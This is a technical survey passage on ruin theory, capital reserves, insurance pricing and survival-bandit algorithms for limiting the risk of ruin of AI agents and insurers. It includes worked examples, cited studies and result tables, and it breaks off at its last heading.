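Halving r after an agent's surplus doubles can break the original guarantee, even though log(1/δ)/B would give that lower value if the agent were starting now. The guarantee depends on those gains to protect the agent later, and a lower r puts them at risk by allowing riskier actions.

Suppose the agent starts with 18 units and makes one-unit bets with a 60% chance of gain. Its chance of ruin before it reaches 36 units is 0.07%. At 36 it recomputes r, and the new value permits bets with a 55% chance of gain. If it makes only those bets from then on, it adds another 0.07% chance of ruin. The total is 0.14%, which exceeds the tolerated 0.1% even though each separate risk is below it.

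Bühlmann describes the same mistake in insurance. In his example, a company starts with its required capital of 81.7, and its surplus grows to 105.3. Its business then doubles, which raises the capital requirement to 115.6. Bühlmann says investors should contribute 33.9, the difference between the two requirements, rather than the 10.3 that would bring the surplus up to 115.6. Asking for only 10.3 counts the accumulated surplus as fresh capital, which he calls a "hidden dividend", and this changes the ruin probability. De Finetti had made the same criticism in 1957.

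If the agent recomputes r at every step and can scale its actions to its surplus, the guarantee can disappear entirely. Consider a bet that loses the whole surplus with probability 0.05% and otherwise increases it by 11%. With δ = 0.001, the bet passes the recomputed gate at every level of surplus, because r is inversely proportional to the stake. After 1,000 bets the probability of ruin is 39%, and an agent that never stops is certain to be ruined. If r stays fixed at its starting value, the agent can make this bet only once, because after a win the stake is 11% larger and no gain would be large enough for the bet to pass the gate.

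Raising r when the surplus falls is safe, since an action that passes at a higher r also passes at the original one. But raising r can stop the agent early. If the agent with 18 units loses its first bet, the recomputed r at 17 units is 0.406, just above the 0.405 of the 60% bet. The agent then has to stop with almost all its capital left, unless it finds a better bet.

To let an agent benefit from growth, a designer can divide δ between periods. The agent gets δ/2 until its surplus doubles, δ/4 until it doubles again, and so on. At the start of each period it computes r from its current surplus and that period's share, and uses it until the next doubling. The shares add up to at most δ, so the lifetime guarantee holds. In the example, this raises the required starting capital from 18 units to 19, and at 38 units the agent may make bets with a 55.5% chance of gain.

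### Tolls for AI agents

The tolls in Chen's *Foundations* paper use the entropic risk measure as their reference risk measure, which is the exponential premium with γ in place of r. Chen doesn't specify a value for γ, while Bühlmann's formula would set it to log(1/δ)/B. Each toll compares an action with its safe default. The contract fixes that default in advance so that an operator who has seen the toll can't lower it by switching to a different default.

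Chen wants a risk measure that gives consistent answers when losses unfold over many steps. The exponential premium meets this requirement because pricing tomorrow's premium as if it were a loss gives today's premium for the whole risk. Chen notes that conditional CVaR, the average of the worst few per cent of losses, can fail this test.

Additivity requires independent risks, so it doesn't cover a mistaken refund split into five parts, which are all wrong together. Chen therefore defines a boundary, such as one company's payments over a set period, and charges each action for the increase it causes in a function of total exposure. Splitting the refund then doesn't lower the total toll, as long as all the parts fall within the same boundary.

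The budget theorem limits an agent's total tolls, but its losses can exceed that limit. For the action that loses 10 with probability 1%, compared with a default that loses nothing, the toll at γ = 0.138 is 0.21, so a budget of 50 allows 235 attempts. Even if every toll is exactly right, there is about a 9% chance that losses reach 50 over those attempts. To get a ruin bound, the designer has to hold capital beyond the toll budget. Ville's inequality shows that losses exceed the budget by log(1/δ)/γ or more with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.001, the designer needs another 50 units of capital, or 100 in all.

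Because Chen's budget never refills, the agent can make at most 235 attempts in total, however much it earns. Under the exponential gate, an agent with 50 units can repeat the action indefinitely if each success brings in at least 0.22 units.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen uses a stricter charge that does limit losses. The system estimates the toll and adds a margin, so that the reserve covers the action's loss with probability at least 1 − α for that step. If the values of α add up to at most 5% over the run, total losses stay within total reserves with probability at least 95%. Dividing the 5% evenly over 100 actions gives each an α of 0.05%. The reserve for the example action must then be the full 10 units, so a budget of 50 allows only five attempts.

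Both guarantees assume that the estimates remain valid while the agent reacts to them. One way to set the margin is conformal prediction, which measures past errors in the estimates and adds enough to cover most of them. The basic method requires that shuffling the old and new cases together doesn't change their joint distribution. An agent that prefers actions with low tolls usually breaks this condition, because it will favour actions whose risk the system has underestimated. Chen acknowledges the problem and points to adaptive versions of the method, but doesn't prove that they work in this setting. The exponential gate also covers adaptive choice only if the agent knows the odds.

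### What the reserves came to in tests

Chen sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding data and making small payments carry no toll. Each of the other four classes has a safe default: a preview instead of an edit, a log entry instead of a deletion, a draft instead of a large payment, and a request to a human instead of a commitment to an outside party.

Chen measured how much capital the system needed before it released a given share of the agents' authority, mostly weighted by the class and size of the action.

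| Environment | Material | Capital to release half | Capital to release three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with 5 scenarios | 289 | 651 |
| Retail orders | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 876 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database changes | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | not reached |

These figures apply to a single scenario or run. One passage in the paper gives the database budget for half release as more than 8,000, the largest budget tested. But the paper also reports 55% release at 8,000, which fits the lower number in its comparison.

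The order reflects how hard the worst actions are to undo. A contract caps the size of refunds, airline bookings involve other companies, and only a backup can restore a deleted table. Deleting a table requires a reserve of about 6,400 units, so no run deleted one at budgets up to 6,250. At 6,500, 53% of runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. The average without any gate was about $1,075, so the price provides little further protection once the budget covers the reserve.

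In the refund simulator, the gate did better than a fixed cap on each action. The cap released 75% of authority with an average loss of $287, while the gate with a budget of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. The simulator also penalizes refusing legitimate requests, so the gate did not reduce losses by blocking everything. Still, five scripted scenarios are weak evidence, and the losses are the ones Chen built into the simulator.

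### The extra charge for irreversible actions

Chen proves that an irreversible action has a positive toll relative to its safe default if three conditions hold. First, in at least one plausible model of the environment, the action never turns out better than the default and sometimes turns out worse by some fixed amount. Second, no later policy can close that gap. Third, the risk measure is sensitive to the difference. These conditions assume most of the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't show how large the toll is.

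The second part of the theorem is that allowing an irreversible action raises the capital needed for the agent's whole set of actions only if that action's worst-case risk exceeds that of every action already allowed. The same is true of Lundberg's bound, because the permitted action with the smallest adjustment coefficient determines the capital requirement. For example, if sending emails has no greater worst-case risk than deleting tables, an operator that already lets an agent delete tables would need no more capital to let it send emails, but each email could still carry a toll.

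Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give irreversibility a larger role. They score each step of an agent's work for uncertainty, how widely damage could spread and other features, then multiply the result by a score for irreversibility. An action that only reads data gets zero, whatever its other scores. Removing irreversibility from the formula lowered the correlation between the resulting risk ranking and their reference ranking from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than removing any other feature caused.

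Xu and colleagues set the premium at (1 + θ) times the expected loss, plus a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. This is bottom-up pricing in Bühlmann's sense, because neither the insurer's capital nor a tolerated ruin probability determines the loadings. They add detail about the risk by pricing each task together with the customer who ordered it and the log of the agent's actions, since the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly at a bank. In a synthetic portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. They generated the losses from their own rules, so the result shows how large the errors from a single price per product can be, but not how accurate the new prices would be on real claims.

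They also found that accurate prices do not prevent losses. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, they reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, but only when they used the risk score to trigger a review or a restricted test run before a dangerous step. An agent that applies the exponential gate to itself prices the risk and limits losses with one calculation, because it uses the price to decide whether to act.

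### Pricing without a loss history

Every rule in this section needs a loss distribution, but insurers have little data on AI agents. Xu and colleagues write that no claim histories for AI agents exist yet. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. Cyber insurers, which spent years defining what counts as a hack, are now revising their terms for AI agents, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

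Waiting for more data may not help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI changes too fast for models built on past losses. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. By the time an insurer has collected enough claims to set a price, those claims come from systems that customers no longer use.

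The exponential premium is especially sensitive to this problem because it gives so much weight to rare large losses. In the earlier example, with capital of 20 and a 1% chance of losing 10, the required gain was 1.07. If the true chance is 2%, the required gain rises to 2.84. If the chance is 1% but the loss is 14, no gain is large enough. A premium based on the average loss would rise by about 100% in the first case and 40% in the second.

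Trout and colleagues think that insurers can still price AI agents if they stop relying on claims alone. They propose using performance tests in place of loss data, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Records of how much a customer uses AI would show the exposure, and frequent monitoring would catch changes during the policy. They point out that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little data. They expect learning to be faster with AI agents, whose cycle of development and use takes about eight months, compared with roughly 50 years for nuclear plants. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

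The nuclear comparison supports only part of their case. It shows that insurers can use engineering knowledge to price a technology before many accidents have happened. But a reactor changes little for decades, so that knowledge stays useful. Performance tests suit rapid change better because they can be repeated for every new model, but they mostly measure common failures. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure's probability is below 1%. For a probability below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs and may have to repeat them for a new model.

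In the figures that Trout and colleagues collected, reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy. Over a similar period, the worst cases became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. A falling frequency lowers the average loss, but the exponential premium can still rise if the largest losses grow.

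Xu and colleagues reply that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself, because its tasks vary too much for past cases to be much help in predicting the next one. They instead insure an agent with a fixed role and limited permissions, which produces comparable records. The number of records needed for accurate pricing grows with the number of features that describe the role. This restricts an exploring agent, because the records used to set its premiums don't cover actions outside its role.

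Experiments can also supply artificial losses. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 68,058 office tasks in isolated workspaces, used fixed rules to convert its failures into monetary losses, and fed the results into a simulated economy of 300 firms. By the end, 84% of firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. The simulation suggests what insurance could do for firms if insurers can price the risk, but it does not show that they can.

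An untried action can be uninsurable because it hasn't been observed for long enough. Gerber considers a risk whose losses arrive at an unknown rate, with a gamma distribution describing the insurer's uncertainty about that rate. The exponential premium is finite only after a minimum period of observation, whose length doesn't depend on how many losses occur during it. Suppose each loss is 10 units and δ = 0.001, and count any earlier knowledge as an equivalent number of observed steps. An agent paid in advance then needs 3 observed steps at capital 50, 31 at capital 20 and 1,000 at capital 10 before any finite payment is enough. The gate forbids the action until then, so the observations have to come from a simulator, a test environment or other agents' records, unless the agent has credit from earlier gains and can put a limit on the loss.

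## Dividing capital among untried actions

The exponential gate works only if the agent knows an action's odds in advance, and it rejects any action that loses on average. An agent that faces several untried actions often can't tell which ones lose on average. Bandit researchers have found a rule for this situation. The agent divides its capital among the actions and stops using an action once that action has lost its share.

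In 2019, Perotto et al. posed the risk of ruin as an open problem and asked, among other things, whether it could be reduced to an older problem so that existing guarantees would apply. Their two candidates were risk-averse bandits, in which the agent prefers arms with steady rewards, and budgeted bandits, in which every action uses up part of a fixed budget. Riou and colleagues supplied the main theory, including the rule for dividing capital.

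### The survival bandit

A survival bandit is a bandit problem in which the agent starts with capital B and must stop once its surplus is zero or less. The agent chooses among K arms for at most T rounds, and each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards between −1 and 1. It tries to maximize its expected total reward. Riou and colleagues concentrate on cases where B is small and T is large, so the agent could earn an amount proportional to T but could be stopped after only B rounds.

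Most of their results are for rewards of −1, 0 or +1. The formulas for one-unit bets still hold for an arm that gains with probability p and loses with probability q. When p is larger than q, the adjustment coefficient r is ln(p/q), and always playing the arm leads to ruin with probability (q/p)^B. Otherwise, r counts as zero and ruin is certain.

Suppose an agent has 10 units and two arms, and each play gains or loses one unit. One arm has a 60% chance of gaining and the other has a 40% chance. If the agent knows which arm is better and always plays it, its ruin probability is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. If it doesn't know, it can give each arm 5 units. The worse arm is certain to lose its share if the agent keeps playing it, so the agent is ruined if the better arm also loses its 5 units, which has probability (2/3)^5, or 13.2%. Not knowing which arm is better therefore raises the risk of ruin almost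 eightfold. With an equal split, the agent would need 20 units to bring the risk back to 1.7%.

### Why early exploration is dangerous

In an ordinary bandit problem, a good algorithm's total regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is impossible in a survival bandit, because a ruined agent loses all the rewards it would have earned later, and that loss is proportional to T. In the example, the better arm yields 0.2 units per round, so the extra ruin probability of 11.4 percentage points reduces expected reward by about 230 units for every 10,000 rounds in the horizon.

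If the agent plays the worse arm once at the start and the better arm from then on, its ruin probability is 2.0%, compared with 1.7% if it always plays the better arm. No policy can always play the better arm both when that is the first arm and when it is the second, because it has to pick one of them in the first round. Riou and colleagues prove more generally that for every policy, there are arms on which some other policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

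Most of the risk of ruin comes in the early rounds, which is also when standard algorithms explore most. When ruin happens in the two-arm example, it takes 50 rounds on average, whether or not the agent knows the better arm. Once the surplus has reached 50, the chance that the better arm will ever ruin the agent is below two in a billion.

*Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) simulated an agent with 10 units of capital and ten arms, whose chances of gain were spread evenly from 45% to 55%. Each method was run 2,000 times for 5,000 rounds. An agent that always played the best arm survived in 86% of runs. The agent survived in 25% of runs with UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms it has tried less often. The agent survived in 36%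 with Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and plays the arm with the best guess.

Perotto, Vakili and colleagues conclude that simple methods survive better than algorithms known to be optimal for ordinary bandits, but their survival rates hardly support this. The best simple method, which picks an arm at random 10% of the time and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average, survived in 37% of runs, one percentage point more than Thompson sampling. The simple methods' advantage is clearer in their measure of regret, which adds the loss from playing inferior arms to the loss from a lower chance of survival. On a scale from 0 for the best arm to 1 for the worst, the simple methods scored between 0.70 and 0.74, Thompson sampling 0.77 and UCB1 0.91.

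### Which splits are reasonable

Since no policy is best for every set of arms, Riou and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if any other policy that does better on some set of arms does worse on another. They apply this standard to both the probability of ruin and the expected reward.

In the two-arm example, each way of dividing 10 units protects the agent better in one case and worse in the other.

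| Units for first and second arm | Ruin if the first arm is better | Ruin if the second arm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 8 and 2 | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 7 and 3 | 5.9% | 29.6% |
| 5 and 5 | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Prior knowledge can justify an unequal split. If the agent is 90% sure that the first arm is better, the best division in whole units is 8 for the first arm and 2 for the second, with an overall ruin probability of 8.0%. Putting everything on the first arm would raise that probability to 11.6%. Riou and colleagues give a general condition for the best shares when the agent's beliefs about the arms are independent. If its beliefs about all arms are the same, it should divide the capital equally.

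### The lower bound on ruin

The central theorem takes any set of positive shares B₁ to B_K that add up to B and compares every policy with the benchmark

exp(−(B₁r₁ + B₂r₂ + … + B_K r_K)),

where r₁ to r_K are the adjustment coefficients of the arms. If a policy's ruin probability is below the benchmark for some arms, it must be above it for others. As Riou and colleagues point out, the benchmark equals the product of K separate ruin probabilities, one for each arm played alone with its own share.

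The proof first assumes that every arm loses on average. Any policy is then ruined, and its losses are split among the arms in some proportions. In that sense every policy divides its capital, even if it wasn't designed to. The real arms may be good, but they can behave like the losing ones for long enough to ruin the agent.

The adjustment coefficient measures how unlikely a good arm is to lose its capital. An arm that wins 60% of its rounds on average is most likely to lose capital through a run in which it wins only about 40%. Each round of such a run multiplies the probability by about exp(−0.081) and loses 0.2 units on average. Each lost unit therefore multiplies the probability by about exp(−0.405), and 0.405 is the arm's adjustment coefficient. A policy that puts less capital behind an arm than the benchmark does is at greater risk of ruin when that arm is the only good one.

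### The EXPLOIT rule

Riou and colleagues call the family of policies that reach the benchmark EXPLOIT. Its rule has three steps:

1. Before the first round, divide B into whole-number shares and open an account for each arm with its share.
2. After each round, add the reward to the account of the arm that produced it.
3. In the next round, play any arm whose account is above zero.

The surplus is the sum of the accounts, so it reaches zero only when all of them are empty. If at least one arm would never lose its whole share, the agent is never ruined. If every arm would eventually lose its share, the agent is ruined whatever order it plays them in. All policies in the family therefore have the same ruin probability, which equals the benchmark. An agent can use the freedom in the third step to seek higher rewards without increasing its risk of ruin.

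For the ten-arm experiment, with one unit for each arm, the formula gives a 43% chance of surviving forever. This is higher than the survival rate of any of the learning methods over 5,000 rounds. One of those methods, which plays the arm with the highest total reward, should belong to the EXPLOIT family, yet it survived in only 31% of runs. A version that counted successes and ignored failures would soon play only one arm and survive in about 31% of runs, so the simulated method may have worked that way.

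The formula also extends the capital rule from known to untried actions. For equal shares, B = log(1/δ)/r becomes B = log(1/δ)/r̄, where r̄ is the average of the adjustment coefficients, with zero for every action that has no edge. This follows directly from the theorem, but Riou and colleagues do not use it to set capital. For a tolerated ruin probability of 0.1%, a known 60% bet requires 18 units. If one action in ten is such a bet and the others lose on average, the agent needs 180 units. If two in ten are, it needs 90. The capital required depends on the proportion of good actions and the size of their edge, so adding ten more untried actions with the same proportion of good ones doesn't change it, apart from rounding.

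The adaptive Lundberg bound could not give this result because it requires every permitted action to have an edge. EXPLOIT can include bad actions because it limits how much each can lose. The designer must still assume, at least, that some action in the set has an edge, since otherwise ruin is certain under any policy that keeps playing.

An agent can avoid ruin completely if one of its options is to do nothing. Riou and colleagues call an arm that always pays zero a "zero arm", and the capital assigned to it never runs out. If the agent in the example assigns 4 units to each of its two arms and 2 units to doing nothing, it always keeps at least 2 units. But there is a 19.8% chance that the better arm loses its 4 units through bad luck and the agent gives it up.

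### Earning more without much more risk

EXPLOIT-UCB divides the capital equally and uses a version of UCB to choose among the open accounts. In round t, it plays the open arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(6 log(t − 1)/N),

where N is the number of times the agent has played that arm. Riou and colleagues prove that for long horizons this earns as much as any policy in the EXPLOIT family can. Its weakness is that it never reopens an account. Suppose the arms have a 60% and a 55% chance of gain and each gets 5 units. The ruin probability is 4.8%, but there is a further 8.3% chance that the 60% arm loses its share while the 55% arm survives. The agent then earns half as much per round for the rest of its life.

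EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE solves this problem by giving every arm another chance after the agent has become richer:

1. Choose a whole number n and run EXPLOIT-UCB with capital B.
2. When the surplus first exceeds nB², divide all of it equally among all the arms, including those with closed accounts.
3. Do the same when the surplus exceeds 2nB², 3nB² and so on.

With B = 10 and n = 1, the agent divides its surplus afresh when it passes 100, 200 and 300. If p is the ruin probability of EXPLOIT-UCB, the ruin probability of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE is at most

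p + p^(nB)/(1 − p^(nB)).

In the first two-arm example, p is 13.2% and the extra term is less than two in a billion. The added risks are tiny and shrink quickly because each new set of accounts is so much larger than the first. Recomputing the exponential gate after every doubling, by contrast, was dangerous because each new value of r allowed the same ruin probability again.

If the agent isn't ruined, its average reward per round approaches that of the best arm, provided that n grows with the horizon T but more slowly than the fourth root of T. Riou and colleagues recommend n = log T and prove that this makes the policy Pareto-optimal for reward as well. With a fixed n, the policy comes very close to that standard and doesn't need to know the horizon. The published version of the paper excludes arms that always pay zero from the reward guarantee, because the agent might settle on one, never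 be ruined, and never earn enough to reopen the other accounts. Restarting exploration after log T rounds could fix this, but the agent would again need to know T.

### The safest arm may not be the best

The arm with the highest average reward can be more likely to lead to ruin than one that earns less, because average reward depends on the difference p − q, while the probability of ruin depends on the ratio p/q. The same arm is best by both measures when every round ends in a gain or a loss of one unit. The best arm can differ between them when some rounds leave the capital unchanged, which is why Riou and colleagues allow a reward of zero.

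In one test setting, an arm gains one unit with probability 50% and loses one with probability 40%, so it earns an average of 0.1 units per round. Another gains one unit with probability 10% and loses one with probability 5%, so it earns an average of 0.05. For an agent that starts with 9 units of capital, the ruin probability is 13.4% on the first arm and 0.2% on the second. An agent on the second arm faces losses less often, like an insurer with fewer claims per year, but for a given starting capital its lifetime ruin probability depends only on the ratio of the loss probability to the gain probability.

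Over 20,000 rounds, always playing the faster arm earns about 1,730 units on average, and always playing the safer one earns about 1,000. An agent that knew the odds could play the safer arm until its surplus reached 30, which takes about 420 rounds, and then switch to the faster one. Its ruin probability would be 0.3% and its average total about 1,970.

The best moment to switch depends on how many rounds remain. An agent given the horizon can detect when its surplus exceeds the number of rounds left. Ruin is then impossible, so the agent can use any ordinary bandit algorithm. For this reason, Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy that ignores the horizon can be Pareto-optimal for reward in every case.

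### Simpler rules and the experiments

Two other groups adjusted UCB directly, without proving a bound on ruin. In *Time is Budget*, Perotto, Pucel and Farges introduced Gambler-UCB1, which replaces the number of rounds in UCB's exploration bonus with the agent's current surplus. After 10,000 rounds, an agent with 10 units left would get half the usual bonus and explore less.

In *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023) changed how UCB combines average reward with the bonus. Their algorithm, GWA-UCB1, raises both to the power m, takes a weighted average with weight α on the bonus, and raises the result to the power 1/m. They chose α = 0.21 and m = 1.30 because these values worked best in an ordinary two-arm problem, but they don't know why that value of m helps.

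They then tested the method on survival bandits with 8, 32 and 128 arms, where one arm had a 55% chance of gain and the rest had 45%. The agent had 10 units per arm. GWA-UCB1 survived most often and earned most in all three cases. In the eight-arm case, an agent that knew the good arm and put all 80 units on it would have a ruin probability of about one in nine million, compared with 13.4% if it split the units equally among the arms.

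Riou and colleagues compared all these methods in six settings with three arms each, using 200 runs of 20,000 rounds. The first column of the table gives each arm's chance of gain and chance of loss in per cent. The formula column gives the EXPLOIT ruin probability calculated from those odds, and the columns after it give the share of runs that ended in ruin.

| Arms (gain/loss) | Capital | Formula | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = log T | UCB | Thompson sampling | Gambler-UCB1 | GWA-UCB1 |
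|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/40, 10/5, 40/60 | 9 | 6.4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 27% | 4% | 3% |
| 48/40, 8/4, 40/50 | 9 | 7.2% | 5% | 10% | 9% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 52/48, 5/4, 40/50 | 9 | 40.3% | 36% | 57% | 60% | 72% | 26% | 36% |
| 55/45, 10/5, 50/50 | 9 | 6.8% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| 48/40, 8/4, 40/50 | 30 | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 50/50, 50.5/49.5, 5.1/4.9 | 30 | 54.9% | 46% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 35% | 36% |

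The formula predicts EXPLOIT-UCB's results well. The largest gap is in the last setting, where the edges are so small that some ruins would happen only after round 20,000. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE had the lowest regret in most settings, and UCB often came close.

One result doesn't fit the theory. In the third setting, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE should be ruined in about 40% of runs, but it was ruined in 57%. With 200 runs, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the simulated program may differ from the algorithm in the proof.

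Thompson sampling did badly with low capital because its random choices often led to ruin, although it had the lowest regret in the fifth setting, where ruin was rare. Gambler-UCB1 was often among the methods with the fewest ruins, but its regret was the highest in almost every setting because it explored too little to find the best arm. GWA-UCB1 had very high regret in four settings and very low regret in two. Riou and colleagues had to shift its rewards from [−1, 1] to [0, 2] because its formula doesn't work with negative averages.

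### When the accounts fail

The exact formula depends on losses being one unit each, so that an account that runs out ends at exactly zero. If rewards can be any number between −1 and 1, an account can fall below zero and use up capital that belongs to other arms. Riou and colleagues therefore close each account up to one unit early, which weakens the guarantee by the equivalent of at most K + 1 units of capital. They haven't proved that the policy is still Pareto-optimal. The best choice for an agent with one unit left may even be an arm that loses on average, if that arm can lose only half a unit at a time.

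Larger losses cause a more serious problem, because the accounts limit the damage from an action only if its largest possible loss is small compared with its share. If an agent divides 50 units equally among ten actions, a single loss of 20 from one action takes that action's share of 5 and another 15 from the rest. The agent of Jarne Ornia and colleagues has a reason to gamble near ruin because it doesn't bear losses beyond its remaining capital, but gambling also puts its later rewards at risk. It can calculate the best balance between gambling and caution for every level of capital because it knows the odds, which an agent with untried actions doesn't.

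The rule also assumes that the odds never change. An arm that gains one unit 60% of the time and otherwise loses one earns about 500 units in 2,500 rounds. If its chance of gain then falls to 40%, its account stays open until the arm has lost those 500 units and its original share. EXPLOIT-UCB may switch sooner because it also uses average rewards, but only if another account is still open. The model also has no states, so an action can't change which actions are available later or how well they work.

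Every trial in a survival bandit also takes a whole round. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) instead studies an agent that divides a fixed number of units among the arms in every round and observes one reward from each arm that receives any. One unit reveals as much about an arm as fifty, so the agent can try a new arm with a single unit while keeping most of its capital on a familiar one. However, the agent has the same number of units every round, so past losses can't ruin it, and the method limits risk with a risk measure instead.

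### Budgets that only shrink

In a budgeted bandit, each play of an arm brings a reward between 0 and 1 and has a separate, positive cost. The agent stops when its budget runs out, so it should generally prefer the arm with the most reward per unit of cost. With a budget of 10, an arm that yields 0.6 and costs 0.5 can be played 20 times for a total reward of 12, while an arm that yields 0.3 and costs 0.2 can be played 50 times for a total of 15.

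The agent here is certain to run out of money and can only choose how to spend it. Even an agent that knows the best arm has to stop, so a learner that runs out doesn't lose an endless stream of later rewards. Regret can therefore grow as slowly as the logarithm of the budget, which is impossible in a survival bandit. Like this budget, Chen's toll budget and the helicopter owner's allowance of five crashes can only shrink.

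Bandits with knapsacks extend the model to several resources, such as money and time, and the agent stops when any of them runs out. The theory usually assumes that the budget grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas a survival bandit's capital can be tiny by comparison. According to Riou and colleagues, Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) let arms refill resources as well as use them up, and achieved regret that grows like log T. But they assumed that one arm earns nothing and safely refills every resource, and an agent with such an arm has no risk of ruin.

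Perotto, Vakili and colleagues argue that survival bandits cannot be reduced to budgeted bandits, a possibility raised in the 2019 paper, because in a survival bandit the same number is both the reward and the change in capital. They also rule out a reduction to risk-averse bandits, which do not include ruin and define safety as steady rewards.

An agent can also use a shrinking budget to make changes that render further exploration unnecessary. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. Its sensors could be detecting either methane or smoke. A gas test would use 6% of the battery and show which it is. Opening the ventilation doors would also use 6% and make the same exit route safe in both cases. If the robot does both, it won't reach the surface.

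Guo and Wang define the smallest budget with which some strategy can keep the chance of a wrong recovery at or below δ. This budget serves the same purpose as the capital rule, but it is too hard to compute exactly when observations are noisy. They prove a minimum for the evidence the agent needs to tell two faults apart. The minimum depends on g, the probability that the agent ends in a state where one plan works for both faults. They measure evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly observations favour the true fault over the other. At δ = 5%, the agent needs at least 2.65 units if g is zero because no such state is within reach. The minimum falls to 0.69 if g is 50%, and to zero if g is 90%.

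In simulations of computer-system failures and of navigation with hidden damage, Guo and Wang's planner had a recovery score 0.12 to 0.34 lower when they removed the actions that make one plan work for several faults. The score fell just as much when they replaced those actions with others of the same cost that didn't have this effect, so the benefit hadn't come merely from having more actions. EXPLOIT has no equivalent to these actions, because its actions never change one another's odds and its capital can be used only for trials.

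## Setting the reserve when the odds are estimated from data

The EXPLOIT rule is for an agent that knows nothing about its actions, but an insurer usually has a record of past gains and losses. Henkes and colleagues ask how much capital an insurer should hold when it has seen n past outcomes and tolerates a lifetime ruin probability of δ. The obvious method, called the plug-in rule, is to estimate the adjustment coefficient r from the record and use the estimate in the capital rule B = log(1/δ)/r as if it were exact. Henkes and colleagues prove that this method raises the probability of ruin above δ.

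### Why the plug-in rule falls short

Suppose an insurer makes one-unit bets that lose 40% of the time and tolerates a ruin probability of 0.1%. It estimates the odds from 500 past bets. If 200 were losses, the plug-in rule gives the right capital, 17.0 units before rounding up. If only 195 were losses, it gives 15.4 units, and the ruin bound rises to 0.19%. If 205 were, it gives 19.0 units and a bound of 0.05%. The two errors are about equally likely, but their bounds average 0.12%, so they don't cancel. Averaged over all possible samples of 500, the bound is about 0.18%. With only 100 observations it is about 0.5%, five times the target.

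To show that this is a general problem, Henkes and colleagues compare how unlikely a misleading sample is with how much harm it does. They measure the first with relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Guo and Wang use. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) when outcomes x follow the distribution Q. For a bet with a true loss probability p and an observed share of losses q, it is

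q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The chance that n observations from P look like a sample from Q is roughly exp(−nD(Q‖P)), a result known as Sanov's theorem.

Let c = log(1/δ)/n, so that the target is a ruin probability of exp(−nc). An insurer whose sample looks like Q holds capital of nc/r(Q). The chance that it draws such a sample and is later ruined is therefore roughly

exp(−n[D(Q‖P) + c·r(P)/r(Q)]).

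When Q equals P, the bracket equals c and the insurer meets its target. If the sample shows slightly fewer losses than expected, the second term in the bracket falls in proportion to the error, while D rises only with the error's square. For a small enough error the fall is larger, so the bracket drops below c. In the example with 500 bets, c is 0.0138 and the lowest value of the bracket is 0.0123, which occurs for samples with about 38% losses. Ruin is therefore most likely to happen when the insurer draws a sample with moderately few losses and then has moderately bad luck on later bets.

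If δ stays fixed, the problem disappears as data accumulate. *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) proves, for a broad family of surplus models, that the estimated coefficient is approximately normal around the true one, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the observation time. But the error can be large after hundreds of bets. After 500 bets with 40% losses, a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient r runs from about 0.23 to 0.58, so the capital required ranges from 30 units down to 12.

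The same mistake occurs when an insurer needs to survive only one period. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate its size exactly for several common loss distributions. With exponential losses, ten observations and a target failure probability of 0.1%, an insurer that plugs in the estimated average loss fails with probability 0.52%. With normal losses, where it must estimate both the mean and the variance, the probability is 1.04%. To compensate, they suggest a stricter nominal target. In the exponential case, the insurer would calculate its capital for a failure probability of about 0.005% to achieve 0.1%, which raises the capital by 44%.

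### The safe buffer

Henkes and colleagues replace the plug-in rule with

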